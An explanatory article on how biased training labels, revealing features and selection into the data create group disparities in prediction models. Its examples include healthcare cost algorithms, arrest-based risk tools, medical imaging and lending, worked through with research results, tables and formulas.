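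The health system spent on average $1,801 less per year on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Black patients had fewer planned operations and specialist visits, but more emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest causes including poverty, transport, distrust of doctors, and doctors' perceptions of Black patients. All the patients had insurance, so lack of coverage was not the reason.

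When Black patients cost less than white patients with the same illnesses, a score that predicts cost accurately understates how ill Black patients are relative to white patients. Suppose, for simplicity, that each condition adds c dollars to a patient's yearly spending, and that Black patients cost d dollars less than white patients with the same conditions, whatever their score. If a predicted cost of s dollars is correct on average for both groups, white patients with that score have an average of s/c conditions and Black patients have (s + d)/c, a gap of d/c. If c were $3,000 and d were $1,800, the gap would be 0.6 conditions. A better forecast of spending cannot reduce this gap, because neither c nor d depends on the model.

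To estimate how many patients this affected, the researchers simulated a correction. They repeatedly replaced a white patient above the cut-off with a sicker Black patient below it, until Black and white patients at the margin were equally healthy. The Black share of patients automatically identified for the programme rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

### Changing the label

The researchers then trained three new models the same way, without race, and changed only the label. "Avoidable" costs are those from emergency visits and hospital stays. The table describes the 3% of patients with the highest scores under each model.

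| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The three models differ modestly in how much cost and illness they capture, but the Black share of the top group nearly doubles. Even the highest share is well below the simulation's 46.5%, because the simulation used the conditions patients turned out to have, while a model has to predict them from the previous year's claims. The retrained model's result is therefore a better estimate of what a hospital could achieve by changing only the label.

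Doctors corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. They would have made up 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among people with similar scores, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

After learning of the results, the tool's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients nationwide. At equal scores, Black patients had a total of 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The manufacturer and the researchers then replaced cost with an index that combined cost and health, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. They planned to bring such changes into later versions. Eight leading health insurers declined to comment, according to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* (2019).

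*Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (2026) uses the study's data to compare two models that differ only in their training label, which is cost for one and the number of conditions for the other. Switching from cost to conditions reduced the racial gap in prediction error by about half a condition per patient. The cost model also overestimated women's number of conditions relative to men's by 0.73, an error that an audit of race alone would have missed. The conditions model did not show this overestimate.

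Replacing one label with another may exchange one bias for another, so Boeschoten and colleagues combined several measures, including costs and chronic conditions, into one estimate of underlying health. Adjusting the cost prediction for race narrowed the gap in chronic conditions only slightly, but the combined measure narrowed it much more. Their method assumes that, among equally healthy people, errors in one measure are unrelated to errors in the others. This is doubtful here because a patient who rarely sees a doctor will have both low costs and few diagnoses.

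### Diagnosis as a record of disease

The number of chronic conditions is itself a count of diagnoses, so it can understate illness in a group with less access to care. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (Chang, Sjoding and Wiens, 2022) studies how this happens when labels come from medical tests. Doctors test only some patients, and developers often label the rest negative because a model trained only on tested patients might not work for untested ones. Many models that predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, use such labels.

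Suppose the test is accurate and, among patients with the same features and group, doctors' choices of whom to test are unrelated to who is ill. Then the miss rate is one minus the testing rate. If two groups each have a 10% risk of illness, and doctors test 80% of one and 50% of the other, the recorded rates of illness are 8% and 5%, respectively.

Chang and colleagues use "disparate censorship" to mean any difference in overall testing rates between groups, and "undertesting" to mean that one group's patients are tested less than others at the same risk. A sicker group needs more tests, so if doctors test half of each group, there is no disparate censorship, but they may be undertesting the sicker one. Examples of unequal testing include lower rates of colon cancer screening for Black patients and biases in the heart examinations that doctors order for women.

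Undertesting doesn't always make a model work worse for one group than another. If the groups have the same distribution of features and the same risk at each value, a model that doesn't see group membership ranks patients equally well in both, although it underestimates everybody's risk. Gaps can appear when the groups differ in either respect. Even then, Chang and colleagues prove that undertesting the lower-risk group causes no gap in ranking, under strong assumptions that include features which fully determine who is ill. Undertesting the group with more disease is more dangerous, particularly if doctors then use the low scores to decide whom to test.

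Testing more people won't help if doctors misread symptoms or X-rays. *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (2020) explains that women can have different symptoms of acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart, and receive delayed care as a result, so labels taken from clinical notes may miss more of their cases. *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis by machine learning algorithms* (2022) points out that similar patterns in chest X-rays may be labeled as disease in one group and "no finding" in a group that doctors underdiagnose.

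### Arrest as a record of offending

Courts' risk tools learn from later arrests rather than later offences. An arrest requires the police to learn of an offence and identify a suspect, so most of the errors are offences missing from the data, though wrongful arrests add some false records.

The evidence of racial bias in arrests is strongest for drug offences, because surveys can ask people about drug use that the police never discovered. *Epidemiology of drug arrests in the United States* (Rouhani, Luo and colleagues, 2024) analysed answers from 25,429 people who had used illegal drugs other than cannabis in the past year. After adjusting for other characteristics, the odds of a drug arrest were 1.92 times as high for Black users as for white users (margin of error 1.30 to 2.84). Black respondents also reported the least drug use and selling.

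The difference in arrests may not come entirely from police treating the same conduct differently. *Statistics on Cannabis Users Skew Perceptions of Cannabis Use* reports that Black people accounted for 13% of cannabis users and 23% of the drug arrests that users reported, but also 24% of purchases. The arrest label therefore looks heavily biased when measured per user but not when measured per purchase. Earlier, the Bureau of Justice Statistics compared surveys from 1991 to 1993 with arrest figures and found an adjusted gap of 23 percentage points between Black people's share of drug arrests and their share of users. It attributed 10 points to race-neutral factors and could not explain the other 13. The gap has also changed over time. Between 2009 and 2019, drug arrests of Black people fell by 37%, more than three times the drop among white people, according to the Pew Charitable Trusts.

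Many researchers regard arrests for violent crime as a better label. *Race and Ethnicity of Violent Crime Offenders and Arrestees, 2018* (Beck, 2021) compared arrests with victims' descriptions of their attackers. Black people made up 35% of offenders in violent incidents that victims had reported to the police and 33% of those arrested, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Similar shares nationwide don't mean that every offence is equally likely to lead to arrest. In *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021) examined about 3.5 million violent crimes known to the police in 16 states, each with one offender and one victim.

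| Offence | Ended in arrest, white offender | Ended in arrest, Black offender |
|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |

For robbery and assault, the label misses a larger share of Black offenders than of white offenders, the opposite of the pattern for drugs. If 20% of each group committed one further robbery and these arrest rates applied, arrests would record 7.2% of the white group and 3.8% of the Black group as reoffenders.

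Much of this difference comes from where the crimes happened. In Memphis, 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest, and 89% of the offenders were Black. In and around Nashville, 54% led to an arrest, and 57% of the offenders were Black. Within each area, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates. The miss rate therefore depends mainly on one feature, the city, but it differs by race when a developer pools data from both areas. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that police may put less effort into crimes with Black victims, or that communities with good reason to distrust the police cooperate less, but they can't tell from their data which explanation is right.

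The choice of offence therefore affects the size of the bias, which group it harms, and how fair a tool appears. *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues, 2023) estimates that four tools that don't use race as an input show much larger racial gaps when researchers compare people with similar estimated offences instead of similar arrests.

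### Human ratings as a record of merit

Employers and universities often have no outcome for the people they turned away, so they train models on past ratings or decisions. These labels are the hardest to check because merit has no independent measure comparable to a blood test or a victim survey. Researchers can instead test for bias by changing only the applicant's name, as in the tests of language models. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) describes a well-known experiment in which applicants with names that suggested they were Black received significantly fewer callbacks. A model trained on those callbacks would have learned from labels that differed between equally qualified people.

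Isley and colleagues tested how biased ratings could affect a model, using 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy. Admissions officers had scored each application from 4 to 20. The researchers treated these scores as the truth, then raised men's and lowered women's by increasing amounts. They trained models on the altered scores without gender as an input. When the average advantage for men reached five points, almost no women remained in the top 20%. Because the researchers added this bias themselves, the result doesn't measure bias in the officers' original scores.

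The original decisions showed little sign of bias. A model trained on the unaltered scores rated the male version of an application 0.67 points below the female version, but the difference nearly vanished when the model had more information about applicants. The first model had apparently used signs of gender in place of relevant facts it lacked.

A hiring tool at Amazon marked down résumés containing words such as "women's". Isley and colleagues note that missing information about applicants could have caused this, though people usually blame biased hiring records. A biased prediction is therefore weak evidence of a biased label unless the researcher can rule out missing information as the cause.

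### Five ways a proxy label can depart from the outcome

The labels discussed so far are wrong because of what they record or fail to record. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) adds errors that arise because earlier decisions affected the outcome. Its framework is a causal diagram, in which arrows show what influences what. In the diagram, past decisions depend on features in the data and on information available only to the human decision-maker, and they may affect both the true outcome and its proxy. The framework identifies five sources of error.

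| Source | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome measurement error | The proxy differs systematically from the outcome of interest. | Spending stands in for illness. |
| Intervention effects | The decision changed the outcome that the data record. | Extra care kept a high-risk patient well, so the patient looks low-risk. |
| Selective labels | The outcome is visible under only one decision. | A court sees new arrests only among defendants it released. |
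| Selection bias | Past decisions depended on people's characteristics, so some groups are over- or under-represented among the recorded outcomes. | Judges detained one group more often. |
| Confounding | Something missing from the data influenced both the decision and the outcome. | A doctor enrolled patients who looked frail, and frailty also made them sicker. |

Measurement error can affect any prediction. The other four problems arise only if the decision influences the outcome or its proxy, so they don't affect a model that estimates the calories in a photographed meal. Two or more can occur together. In the health-cost study, the care programme might have changed both the health measures and the costs, so Obermeyer and colleagues ran separate checks to rule out a large effect.

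The framework concerns errors in general, and any of its five sources can be the same for every group. They contribute to group disparities when the error or the earlier decision differs between groups. Identifying the source also helps show which evidence is relevant. For example, a second measure of health can reveal that spending is a poor proxy for illness, but it can't show how a treated patient would have fared without treatment.

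### When the recorded label is the right target

An institution may reply that it wants to predict cost or arrest itself, just as a bank may care only about defaults. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that cost was a reasonable choice, since the care programme existed partly to save money. The Society of Actuaries also judged ten widely used tools by how well they predicted cost. If spending is the true outcome, the label is wrong only where there are billing errors.

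For some decisions, the recorded event is the right label because it is what the institution has to deal with. An insurer setting aside money for next year's claims needs to know what it will spend, whatever the reasons. A jail planning how many beds it needs should count arrests, including wrongful ones.

Obermeyer and colleagues report that extra-care programmes don't reduce spending overall. They prevent medical crises but increase spending on primary care and help at home. A hospital interested only in money should therefore predict avoidable costs rather than total costs, which would also select more Black patients. Even illness is a proxy if the hospital wants to help the patients who would benefit most, because they are not necessarily the sickest.

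Arrest is a poor prediction target for a judge who detains people to prevent crime. Suppose two defendants are equally likely to reoffend, but one lives where the police make more arrests. That defendant has a higher predicted risk of arrest, but detaining them prevents no more crime than detaining the other.

Guerdan and colleagues recommend a thought experiment called the Oracle Test, which Chouldechova and other researchers proposed for child welfare tools. The user imagines a model that predicts the recorded label perfectly and considers what concerns would remain. The insurer would have an ideal budget forecast, but the hospital would still pass over sick patients on whom doctors spend little, and the judge would still mistake the effects of policing for offending. Whether a label is biased thus depends on the decision it informs, so a spending forecast that is accurate for budgeting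 can be biased when used to allocate care.

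## How revealing features and biased labels act together

Biased labels create the largest disparity between two groups when the features reveal group membership. If the features contain no information about group, a classifier that never sees the protected attribute averages over correctly and incorrectly labeled records and makes the same error for everyone.

### The score as a weighted average

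A blind score is the average recorded label among people with the same features. Separating those people by group gives

s(x) = Σₐ P(A = a | X = x) · P(Y = 1 | X = x, A = a)

The first factor is group a's share of the people with features x. The second is the rate of recorded positive outcomes among group a's members with those features. This is the law of total probability, so it holds for any score that matches the recorded rates.

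Suppose 60% of a lender's applicants repay, regardless of their group or features, but its files wrongly list 30% of the loans that group 2 repaid as defaults. The recorded repayment rate is then 0.6 in group 1 and 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 in group 2. If w is group 2's share of the people with some set of features, their score is

0.6(1 − w) + 0.42w = 0.6 − 0.18w

Among 1,000 applicants whose features are common in group 2, 900 belong to that group. Of those 900, 540 repay, but only 378 are recorded as repaying. Of the 100 from group 1, 60 repay and all 60 are recorded, so the score for this set is 0.438. For another 1,000 applicants, with 900 from group 1 and 100 from group 2, the score is 0.582. A lender with a threshold of 0.5 refuses everyone in the first set and approves everyone in the second, although 600 people in each set repay.

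The lender refuses 100 members of group 1 because they resemble group 2, even though the files record group 1's repayments correctly. It also approves 100 members of group 2 who resemble group 1. In the next table, the groups are still equal in size, and the rows differ only in how much the features reveal about group membership. In each row, half the applicants have one set of features and half have another.

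| Group 2's share of each set | Scores | Group 1 approved | Group 2 approved | Average score, group 1 | Average score, group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0.510 and 0.510 | 100% | 100% | 0.510 | 0.510 |
| 60% and 40% | 0.492 and 0.528 | 60% | 40% | 0.514 | 0.506 |
| 90% and 10% | 0.438 and 0.582 | 90% | 10% | 0.568 | 0.452 |
| 100% and 0% | 0.420 and 0.600 | 100% | 0% | 0.600 | 0.420 |

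The average score across both groups is 0.51 in every row, which is 0.09 too low, but more revealing features shift this error onto group 2. Group 1 loses the most loans in the second row, where the features are only slightly informative and many of its members fall just below the threshold.

With uninformative features, everyone's score is too low by the same amount, and the effect on decisions depends on the threshold. With a score of 0.51, everyone still gets a loan. If group 2 made up 60% of applicants, the score would be 0.492 and the lender would refuse everyone. There would be no disparity between the groups, but no creditworthy applicant would get a loan.

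### Who bears the error in medical images

Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023), in *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*, applied the same formula to programs that detect disease. They used AUC to measure group separability, which is how well a classifier can identify people's groups from the features. Across eleven combinations of dataset and attribute, the AUC ranged from 0.64 for sex in retinal photographs to 0.99 for sex in chest X-rays.

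Researchers relabelled a random 25% of one group's sick patients as healthy, trained models on the altered and the original labels, and tested them all on the original labels. In the five combinations of dataset and protected attribute where a model predicted group membership with an AUC below 0.9, neither group had a statistically significant drop in accuracy. Where the groups were easier to tell apart, the mislabelled group lost more accuracy, while the other group was mostly unaffected. In one set of chest X-rays, however, accuracy also fell for men, whose labels were correct. The researchers think the model had learned separate rules for men and women, which left it with fewer examples for each.

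The lack of damage at low separability is partly due to the small number of labels changed. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (Jones and Glocker, 2025) points out that when features reveal nothing about group membership, the weights in the formula are the groups' shares of the whole population. Mislabelling a group then lowers everyone's scores, only slightly if the group is small but more if it is large.

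Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, varied both group size and separability, or how easily a model could tell the groups apart. They trained models to recognise dense breast tissue in mammograms and grouped the images by scanner manufacturer. Manufacturer suited this test because a model could identify it perfectly, though it is not a protected attribute. For comparison, they divided the images at random into three groups that no model could tell apart.

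In one group at a time, they relabeled 30% of the patients in the less extreme of the two dense categories as not dense. They set each model's threshold to give an overall false positive rate of 10%, using either correct or biased labels. The table gives true positive rates, measured against correct labels.

| Mislabelled group | Its rate before mislabelling | After, threshold from correct labels | After, threshold from biased labels | Other two groups, threshold from biased labels |
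|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random third of images | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.83 and 0.83 |
| Fujifilm (2.7% of images) | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.90 and 0.91 |
| GE (8.3%) | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.93 and 0.90 |
| Hologic (89%) | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.84 and 0.83 |

When the label errors were in a small group that the model could identify, that group bore nearly all the loss. Mislabelling a random third affected all three groups alike. When the errors were in the Hologic images, the other groups were affected too, although the model could tell the groups apart perfectly. The simple formula does not predict this, because it assumes that the model has learned each group's recorded rate exactly. In practice, a model with few Fujifilm or GE examples can apply to them what it learned from the majority.

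The choice of threshold matters because a correctly detected case counts as a false positive if it was mislabeled as negative. Keeping the apparent false positive rate at 10% then requires a higher threshold, which makes the model miss more real cases. For Hologic images, this accounts for most of the fall from 0.92 to 0.52.

### Flipped labels and missing people in seven datasets

Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, compared biased labels with another commonly suspected cause of disparities, having too few members of a group in the training data. Five of their datasets are tables: Adult (income), COMPAS (reoffending), Communities and Crime, Folktables (employment) and German Credit. The other two are sets of images: chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and photographs of skin conditions (Fitzpatrick17k).

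In the training data, they changed some or all of the disadvantaged group's positive labels to negative, or removed some or all of its members. They did not change the test data, so errors were measured against the original labels. None of the models received the protected attribute. To measure the strength of the proxies, they trained a separate classifier to predict that attribute from the other features and calculated its AUC, the same measure as group separability.

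The table shows the equal-opportunity gap, which is the advantaged group's true positive rate minus the disadvantaged group's. The values are averages over ten runs, using logistic regression for tabular data and neural networks for images.

| Dataset and attribute | Proxy strength (AUC) | Gap, original data | Gap, 20% of positives flipped | Gap, all positives flipped | Gap, group absent from training |
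|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH X-rays, gender | 0.998 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.48 | 0.06 |
| Adult, marital status | 0.989 | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.29 |
| Communities and Crime, race | 0.985 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| Adult, gender | 0.935 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.55 | 0.21 |
| Fitzpatrick17k, skin type | 0.895 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| German Credit, age | 0.794 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| COMPAS, race | 0.694 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
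| Folktables, race | 0.682 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.05 |

Flipping every positive label raised the gap by at least 0.27 in the four cases with the strongest proxies and by no more than 0.04 in the two with the weakest. On the Adult dataset, flipping the labels of only a fifth of high-earning women more than doubled the gap between men and women.

Biased labels can greatly lower both groups' true positive rates while barely changing the gap between them. In COMPAS, where the positive outcome is not reoffending, flipping all of Black defendants' positive labels cut their true positive rate from 0.68 to 0.07. White defendants' rate also fell, from 0.85 to 0.22, although their labels were correct. With a different model, a support vector classifier, both rates fell to zero and the gap disappeared. On Adult, by contrast, women's rate fell from 0.53 to 0.05, while men's fell only from 0.61 to 0.60.

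The weighted average explains both patterns. A model that can identify women applies their false records almost entirely to them, while a model that can't reliably distinguish Black from white defendants lowers everyone's score. Folktables also has weak proxies, but the damage was milder, with rates falling from 0.83 to 0.75 for white people and from 0.79 to 0.66 for others. The mislabelled group makes up only 11% of that dataset, so its records carry less weight than those of Black defendants in COMPAS.

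These datasets differ in many ways besides proxy strength. Ceccon and colleagues therefore removed features from Adult and Folktables one at a time, choosing those most closely correlated with the protected attribute. As the proxies became weaker, flipped labels widened the gap less, especially on Adult. This is better evidence that proxy strength matters, although removing a feature also removes any information it carries about the outcome.

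Leaving people out of the training data usually had much less effect than mislabelling them. In the main results, removing 80% of the disadvantaged group did not significantly widen the gap in any dataset. Removing the whole group widened the gap significantly for gender in Adult and in the X-rays, but narrowed it for marital status in Adult. A model trained only on one group can work for another if their features relate to the outcome in the same way. This holds less well for women in Adult, whose true positive rate dropped from 0.53 to 0.41 when the training data contained only men.

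Ceccon and colleagues also suggest that leaving out the disadvantaged group may be better if some labels are biased. When 20% of the group's positive labels were flipped, excluding the group reduced the gap in six of the eight cases. But the change was larger than one standard deviation across runs only for marital status in Adult, so the evidence for this advice is weak. The researchers warn against using their results to justify neglecting inclusion, and recommend saving scarce, carefully labelled data for testing.

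The experiments also simplify how bias arises. The researchers removed people and flipped labels at random within a group, but real errors often depend on other features, just as arrest rates depend on the city. The test data were unbiased only in the sense that nobody had altered them, since the COMPAS labels treated as correct record arrests rather than offences.

### Biased labels can make groups more separable

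Proxy strength measures how much the features could reveal about group, but a model may not use all of that information. A model is more likely to use it when trained on biased labels, because knowing someone's group then helps to predict the recorded label. Jones and colleagues found that their disease models trained on biased labels contained more information about group when the images contained more. They found no significant relationship of this kind in models trained on the original labels.

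Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, studied the effect in models that outline objects in pictures. In a dataset of 30,000 face images, they left the outlines for men unchanged and shrank a growing share of the outlines for women. They then examined the numbers each model calculated from an image before drawing the outline.

| Women's outlines altered | AUC for predicting gender from the model's internal numbers | Distance between the groups' averages | Silhouette score |
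|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.979 | 7.5 | 0.14 |
| 25% | 0.996 | 13.4 | 0.35 |
| 50% | 0.998 | 16.8 | 0.41 |
| 100% | 0.997 | 19.0 | 0.54 |

The silhouette score measures how cleanly the groups form separate clusters and can't exceed 1. The AUC had little room to rise because the model could already distinguish men from women almost perfectly. The groups moved much further apart on the other two measures as the labels became more biased. The men's and women's pictures stayed the same throughout, so the labels must have caused the change.

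The results were less clear in two other datasets. For skin lesions, the silhouette score rose only from 0.04 to 0.10. For cell images, three measures of separation were lower with 75% of the labels biased than with none, and all three exceeded their starting values only when every label was biased. The researchers had tinted one group of cell images, which made the groups easy to tell apart from the start.

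Greater separation between the groups went with greater harm in the face images. The researchers measured accuracy as the overlap between predicted and true outlines. Women's accuracy was 5.5 percentage points below men's when half of the women's training outlines were too small, and 21 points below when all of them were. Three methods of making the model's internal representations of the groups more alike did not help much, leaving gaps of 5.5 to 6.7 points when half of the outlines were altered. The same methods helped more with skin lesions, where they cut the gap from 19.6 points to between 13 and 14.

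### When an extra feature makes predictions worse

Many people who build prediction models include every feature they have. They reason that useful features improve the predictions and useless ones do no harm, because the trained model won't use them. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues call this the "kitchen sink" approach and name the economist Charles Manski among its supporters. Danesi and colleagues similarly advise beginning by training on all the variables.

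With enough data, the reasoning is correct for the label used in training. It can fail for the true outcome. Let X be the features already in a model and Z a feature that the developer might add. The prediction without Z is E[Y | X], and with Z it is E[Y | X, Z]. If D is the change in a person's prediction when Z goes in, the theorem of Zanger-Tishler and colleagues says that

error with Z − error without Z = E[D²] − 2 · E[Cov(D, Y* | X)]

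Error here means the average squared distance between the prediction and the true outcome Y*. The first term is positive whenever Z changes any predictions. The second reduces the error to the extent that Z moves predictions in the right direction among people with the same X. Adding Z therefore reduces the error only if the second term outweighs the first.

The theorem leads to a sign condition when the prediction changes by a fixed amount for each unit of Z. The developer should leave Z out if, among people with the same X, its correlation with the recorded label has the opposite sign to its correlation with the true outcome. The same applies if Z affects the predictions but has no correlation with the true outcome.

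This condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the same setting, the formula implies that adding Z helps only if its average covariance with the true outcome has the same sign as its covariance with the label and is more than half as large. A feature whose two covariances have the same sign can therefore still do harm, because the model gives it too much weight.

The lender with the misrecorded loans meets the condition for leaving a feature out. Its two sets of applicants repay equally often, but the files show fewer repayments in the set dominated by group 2. If the lender uses the feature that distinguishes the two sets, the average squared distance between the scores and the correct value of 0.6 is 0.0133. Without the feature, everyone scores 0.51, which is still too low, but the average squared distance falls to 0.0081 and the gap between the groups disappears.

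### Past arrests and policing

Deciding whether a court's risk tool should use a defendant's neighbourhood is harder, because the tool usually uses past arrests as well. Suppose two people have four past arrests each. If the police catch about half of all offences in the first person's neighbourhood and a quarter in the second's, the first person probably committed about eight offences and the second about sixteen. Among people with the same number of arrests, living in a heavily policed area is therefore a sign of less offending. It is also a sign of more future arrests, because the heavier policing continues.

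Statisticians call past arrests a collider because offending and policing both affect them. Even if offending and policing are unrelated in the whole population, they are negatively related among people with the same arrest record. Of two people with the same number of arrests, the one who was policed less has probably offended more.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues model this with standardised variables (mean 0, variance 1). The effect of policing on arrests is α, the effect of offending on arrests is γ, and the correlation between past and future offending that does not come from the neighbourhood is δ. If the neighbourhood has no effect on offending, then among people with the same past arrests, its covariance with future offending is −αγδ, while its covariance with future arrests is positive.

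When all three values are 0.4, as in their simulation, these covariances are −0.064 and 0.310. The model's equations then give the following average squared errors, where 1 is the error from predicting the average for everyone.

| Features in the model | Error for future arrests | Error for future offending |
|---|---|---|
| Past arrests | 0.950 | 0.978 |
| Past arrests and neighbourhood | 0.835 | 1.140 |

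The larger model, which includes neighbourhood, predicts offending worse than no model would, but a developer who checked its predictions only against arrests would conclude that neighbourhood was very useful.

The conclusion changes if neighbourhood has a strong enough effect on offending. With the other values unchanged, neighbourhood stops being a sign of less offending when that effect reaches about 0.09. But including it doesn't improve predictions of offending until the effect reaches about 0.38, nearly as strong as the effect of policing on arrests. Between these two values, neighbourhood is a sign of more offending, but the model trained on arrests gives it so much excess weight that dropping it still makes the predictions more accurate.

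### Two tests with real data

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues first examined 25,918 felony cases from a large American county between 2013 and 2019. One model predicted rearrest from age and the number of past arrests. The other also used whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed district. Since nobody knows who actually reoffended, the researchers simulated it. They assumed that each person's log-odds of reoffending (the logarithm of the chance of reoffending divided by the chance of not doing so) were

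−1 − age/100 + (past arrests)/2 + ρ × (heavily policed district)

Here ρ is the assumed link between the district and offending among people of the same age with the same number of arrests. For a 30-year-old with two past arrests, the chance of reoffending is 43% outside a heavily policed district. If ρ is −0.5, it is 31% inside one.

The model without the district predicted simulated offending better when ρ was negative, and the model with the district did better when ρ was sufficiently positive. To justify including the district, a developer would therefore have to believe that ρ is sufficiently positive. This is an assumption about offending that can't be checked with the case study's data, even though the arrests and defendants were real.

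The second test included a measure of the outcome itself. It used data from Obermeyer and colleagues' health-cost study, which they released in synthetic form to protect patients' privacy. Both models predicted medical spending. The larger one used 150 features, including race, sex, age and past spending, while the smaller one used only the 128 that described current health. The researchers then counted how many of the patients each model selected had at least three chronic diseases the following year.

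The smaller model found more of these high-need patients at every programme size, and more of the patients it selected were Black. It couldn't use race or past spending to predict that someone would receive less care than their illnesses required. This is stronger evidence than the arrest simulation, but the researchers removed all 22 features together, so it doesn't show which of them made the larger model miss more of these patients. The researchers also still measured need by counting diagnoses.

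### What "more data" can fix

Risk models may have too many features, a problem that Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, describes less precisely as too much data. Adding more people with the same biased records, by contrast, reduces random error but also brings the model closer to the recorded rate, which is wrong. The lender's score for applicants who resemble group 2 would settle at 0.438 however many loans the lender added.

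Using every available feature is sound for some kinds of label error. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that extra features still help if the label equals the true outcome plus noise unrelated to any of the features. Their formula gives the same result if every positive outcome is equally likely to be missing from the records. The scores are then too low, but each useful feature still moves them in the right direction. Adding a feature can do harm when the label errors vary with that feature.

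Dropping a relevant feature can also widen the gap in errors between groups with different averages, as Khani and Liang showed, and it can make predictions less accurate. In Broward County, women were recorded as reoffending less often than men with the same COMPAS score, so adding sex would make predictions of recorded reoffending more accurate. If the police are equally likely to catch men and women who reoffend, adding sex should improve predictions of actual reoffending too. If they are more likely to catch the men, some of the recorded difference is label bias, and adding sex would improve predictions of actual reoffending only if the true difference were more than half the recorded one.

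## Who enters the training data

A lender has no repayment record for the people it refused, and the police have no search result for the people they never searched. Selection bias is the resulting difference between the people in the data and the people the classifier will be used on. When Ceccon and colleagues randomly removed members of a group from the training data, the gap between groups usually changed little. Lenders, police officers and doctors don't choose people at random, so their choices can widen the gap more.

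### Selection on features, outcomes and unrecorded information

Selection into the training data can depend on a recorded feature, as when a loan officer lends only to people with long credit histories. It can depend on the outcome, as when defaulters tend to ignore a survey of past borrowers. It can also depend on unrecorded information, such as how applicants come across in an interview, if the officer considers that too.

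Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, use causal diagrams to work out when selection distorts a model. If Z stands for the model's inputs and S = 1 for being in the data, Bayes' rule gives

P(Y | Z) / P(Y | Z, S = 1) = P(S = 1 | Z) / P(S = 1 | Z, Y)

The left side compares the chance of an outcome among everyone with its chance among the people in the data. The two are equal if, among people with the same inputs, selection into the data doesn't depend on the outcome. In the diagram, this means the inputs block every path between selection and outcome.

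The table applies this condition to a blind classifier with unlimited data. The first four rows are based on the analysis by Pfohl and colleagues, and the last row follows from the same condition.

| What determines who is in the data | If group adds nothing once the features are known | If people with the same features differ by group |
|---|---|---|
| Features | Scores are correct | Scores are wrong for each group, as they would be without selection |
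| Group | Scores are correct | Scores are wrong, and the error depends on the mix of groups in the data |
| Outcome | A given score is wrong by the same amount in every group | The error can differ between groups |
| Outcome together with features or group | The error can differ between groups | The error can differ between groups |
| Unrecorded information related to the outcome | The error can differ between groups | The error can differ between groups |

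The bank's applicants with medium credit histories are an example of the second row. In the version where 21 of 30 applicants in group 1 and 6 of 15 in group 2 repaid, the blind score was 0.6. If the bank had lent to only 5 of the 15 in group 2, and 2 had repaid, the score would have been 23 out of 35, or 0.66, which is closer to group 1's rate of 0.7 and further from group 2's rate of 0.4.

When the chance of entering the data depends on the outcome, the outcome's odds in the data differ from its true odds. In one simulation by Pfohl and colleagues, 80% of people with a positive outcome entered the data but only 40% of people with a negative outcome did, so a true chance of 50% appeared as 67%. In another, positive cases entered at a rate of 50% in one group and 25% in the other, while negative cases entered at 80% in both. A true chance of 50% then appeared as 38% in the first group and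 24% in the second. A classifier that doesn't see group membership blends the two groups' figures, as it does with biased labels.

Models trained on 50,000 selected people and tested on 20,000 drawn without selection gave results that matched the theory. Real datasets are smaller, so otherwise harmless selection on features can leave a model with too few examples of some kinds of people.

### Biased searches and the people they add to the data

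Selective labels are outcomes recorded only for people who received a certain earlier decision. They don't bias the model's scores if that decision depended only on the model's inputs, but it usually also depended on something the decision-maker noticed and didn't record.

*Bias In, Bias Out?* (Rambachan and Roth, 2020) shows that a model trained on the results of prejudiced decisions can favor the group that the prejudice was against. The paper models police officers who decide which pedestrians to search for contraband. The officers estimate the chance q that a person is carrying contraband from recorded features, such as age and location, and unrecorded ones, such as how the person behaves.

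An officer gains 1 from finding contraband and loses c with every search. Officers also gain an extra τ from searching a Black person. Economists call this taste-based discrimination, because the officers act as if they had a preference for searching that group. They search a white person if the probability q of finding contraband is at least c, and a Black person if q is at least c − τ, so greater bias lowers the threshold for Black people.

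A data scientist then trains a model on the search results, using race and the recorded features. The theorem is that, as τ rises, the predicted risk for Black people with any given features falls or stays the same, while the predicted risk for white people does not change.

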